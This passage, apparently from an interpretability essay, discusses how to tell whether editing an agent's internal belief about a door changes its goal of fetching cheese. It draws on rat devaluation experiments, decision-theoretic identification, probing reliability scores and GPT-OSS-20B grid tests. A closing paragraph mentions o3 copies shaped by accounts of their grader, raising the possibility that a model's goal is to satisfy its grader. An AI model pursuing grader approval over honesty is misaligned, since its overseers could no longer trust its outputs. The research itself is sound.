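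In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats could eat one of two foods freely for an hour, then had ten minutes to choose between the actions that had previously earned those foods. Neither action produced food during the choice, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. The experimenters then offered both foods directly to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had been eating.

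The simplest version for the edited agent is to put the cheese on the near side of the door. An agent that values it at 1 should take it, and one that values it at 0.5 should still prefer the crumb. The editor can also reduce the cheese's value, such as by telling a language model that cheese now earns only 0.2. If the agent keeps going to where the cheese used to be, or ignores the lower value, it may have started to seek the place for its own sake. As with the rats, an agent that can still learn should not collect anything during the test.

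An agent can fail these tests even if its goal hasn't changed. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* distinguishes three kinds of failure: the animal may not know what its action does, may not register what the outcome is worth, or may be unable to combine the two. An edit could damage the ability to combine them while leaving the belief and the goal intact.

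*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that agents planning with a successor representation adapt less easily to changed connections between places. Such an agent might pass every test that changes the cheese's value and still fail to find a way around a door that it correctly represents as shut. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests separately how people adapt to changed rewards and changed connections. Participants learned two sequences of images that led to different rewards. The experimenters later swapped either the rewards or the last images of the sequences, then asked which starting image participants preferred. Testing the unedited agent with both kinds of change would reveal any such weakness that existed before the edit.

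### Letting the agent see the door

An agent that believes the door is shut should change its mind when it sees the door open. It can then be certain of getting cheese worth 1, so it should go through. If the agent instead values the cheese at only 0.5, seeing the open door won't change its choice.

This test does not expose the peculiar agent from the earlier example, which values everything half as much when the door is open. It then values the cheese at 0.5 and the crumb at 0.3, so it also goes through. A lever that opens the door does expose it. An agent with an ordinary changed belief would give up as much as 0.4 to pull the lever, since it would get cheese worth 1 instead of a crumb worth 0.6. The peculiar agent would give up nothing, because opening the door would leave it with cheese worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 it now expects from the crumb. An agent that had lost interest in cheese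 would also give up nothing.

The lever is an example of moral hazard, which in decision theory means that the person choosing can influence the state. Many decision theorists have held that beliefs can be identified from choices only in such cases. Baccelli argues that influence is sufficient but not necessary. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that if one of two sources of information is more informative than the other, an observer can also recover both beliefs and state-dependent worth from how often people choose each option under each source.

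Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the agent receives a report that the door is open and is told that the report has an even chance of being pure noise. If the report is genuine, the door is certainly open. The editor asks the agent to bet on whether the report was noise, and the bet counts only if the door turns out to be open. Of 100 such reports, 50 are genuine, and the door is open each time. Among the 50 noisy ones, an agent that believes the door has a 0.4 chance of being open expects to find it open 20 times, so it should put the chance of noise at 20/70, or 29 percent. An agent whose belief is still 0.8 should say 40/90, or 44 percent. Once the door is open, the agent has no reason to care whether the report was noise, so how much it values cheese shouldn't affect its answer. This test would suit a language model better than a maze agent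 that cannot take bets.

An edited belief may resist evidence because of how the edit was made. If an editor reapplies the edit at every step, as Bush and colleagues did with part of theirs, the agent cannot change its mind however clearly it sees the door. The belief then looks like a stubborn preference. The same happens if the edit sets a probability to exactly zero, because an agent that updates by the rules of probability can never raise it. The editor should make the edit once and keep the probability above zero.

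Agents also sometimes fail to use evidence they can see. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have believed that keys are useful and failed to check whether this one was, but under the test of evidence its behavior looks like a preference for keys.

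### Comparing the edit with other edits

Random edits of the same size, as in the Sokoban experiments, help show whether an edit's content matters. If random edits also turn the agent away from the cheese, general disruption may explain the original result.

Comparing an intended edit with only one random edit can lead to the wrong conclusion, because that random edit may work unusually well or badly. When Bush and colleagues edited the path of their Sokoban agent in the first of its three layers, the intended patterns succeeded 94.6 percent of the time and random patterns 33.7 percent. But the success rate for random patterns had a standard deviation of 32.7 percentage points across five sets, so some random edits must have worked far better than others.

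Random edits are also a lenient comparison, since many may change activity that doesn't affect later layers. A stricter comparison would be to edit the agent's belief about a different door that leads nowhere useful. This changes something the network represents but should not affect its pursuit of cheese.

The editor should also try to change the goal on purpose, by reducing the network's representation of what the cheese is worth, to check that the tests can detect a changed goal. If the agent's behavior stays the same after this edit, its good results after the door edit are only weak evidence that its goal was preserved. But an edit that affects only the goal may be as hard to find as one that affects only the belief, and the editor has to verify both with the same imperfect tests.

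### Reading the belief and the goal

An editor with access to the network's activity can fit one read-out for the door and another for the goal, then check which one changes after the edit. The editor should fit both before the edit, so that they can't adapt to its effects, and with the cheese in many places. If the cheese is always behind the door during fitting, the read-out meant for the goal may be detecting the door instead. Experimenters move the reward in mouse studies for the same reason.

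Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned this check into two scores. Completeness measures how close the read-out of the edited property comes to its intended value, and selectivity measures how little the read-outs of other properties change. Both run from 0 to 1. They combine the scores as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

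For instance, an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.8 has a reliability of about 0.85. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its low completeness would reduce its reliability.

Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT, an older language model, by changing whether it represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. They measured the results with read-outs trained on data that was not used to make the edits, and chose that data so that the subject's number was unrelated to that of another nearby noun. Every method traded off completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that replaced one value with another did better than methods that tried to erase the property, which suggests that an edit to the door belief should replace "open" with "shut" rather than just delete "open".

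Read-outs can also show when a model that seems to have lost its goal is acting on a mistaken belief. Arghal and colleagues decoded GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these matches must be coincidental, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87 percent against 82.5), so the read-out missed some of the information the model had.

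Arghal and colleagues' results suggest that a door would be harder to read from the model's activity than a goal. Their read-out usually found the goal's approximate location but was worse at detecting walls. Its overall accuracy also fell from 75 percent before the model reasoned about its move to 60 percent afterward, so an editor has to compare read-outs from the same stage. When they tried replacing the model's activity, changing a single layer had no effect on its moves, but replacing all the layers at once did. A read-out can therefore show that an edit succeeded in one layer while the rest of the network still uses the original information.

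### Beliefs about reward

Suppose the editor makes the agent believe that the cheese has gone bad. The agent still fetches the lamp and the bell, but it ignores the cheese, even on the near side of the door, and ignores a lever that opens the door. This behavior matches the pattern for a changed goal. But if the agent then learns that the cheese is fresh, it wants the cheese again, as expected if only a belief had changed.

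Both descriptions are correct. The agent has stopped pursuing cheese because of a belief about whether cheese will give it what it wants. The two copies of o3 that read opposite accounts of their grader were in a similar position. The documents changed one copy's goal if "be honest" counts as the goal, but if the goal was to satisfy the grader, they changed only a belief about how to do that.

No further test can settle which description to use, so the editor has to decide before the edit which goal should stay fixed. Any loss of interest in cheese counts as damage if the agent only has to fetch cheese. But if the agent is supposed to feed someone, a correct edit should make it lose interest in bad cheese, and the editor should check whether it looks for other food.
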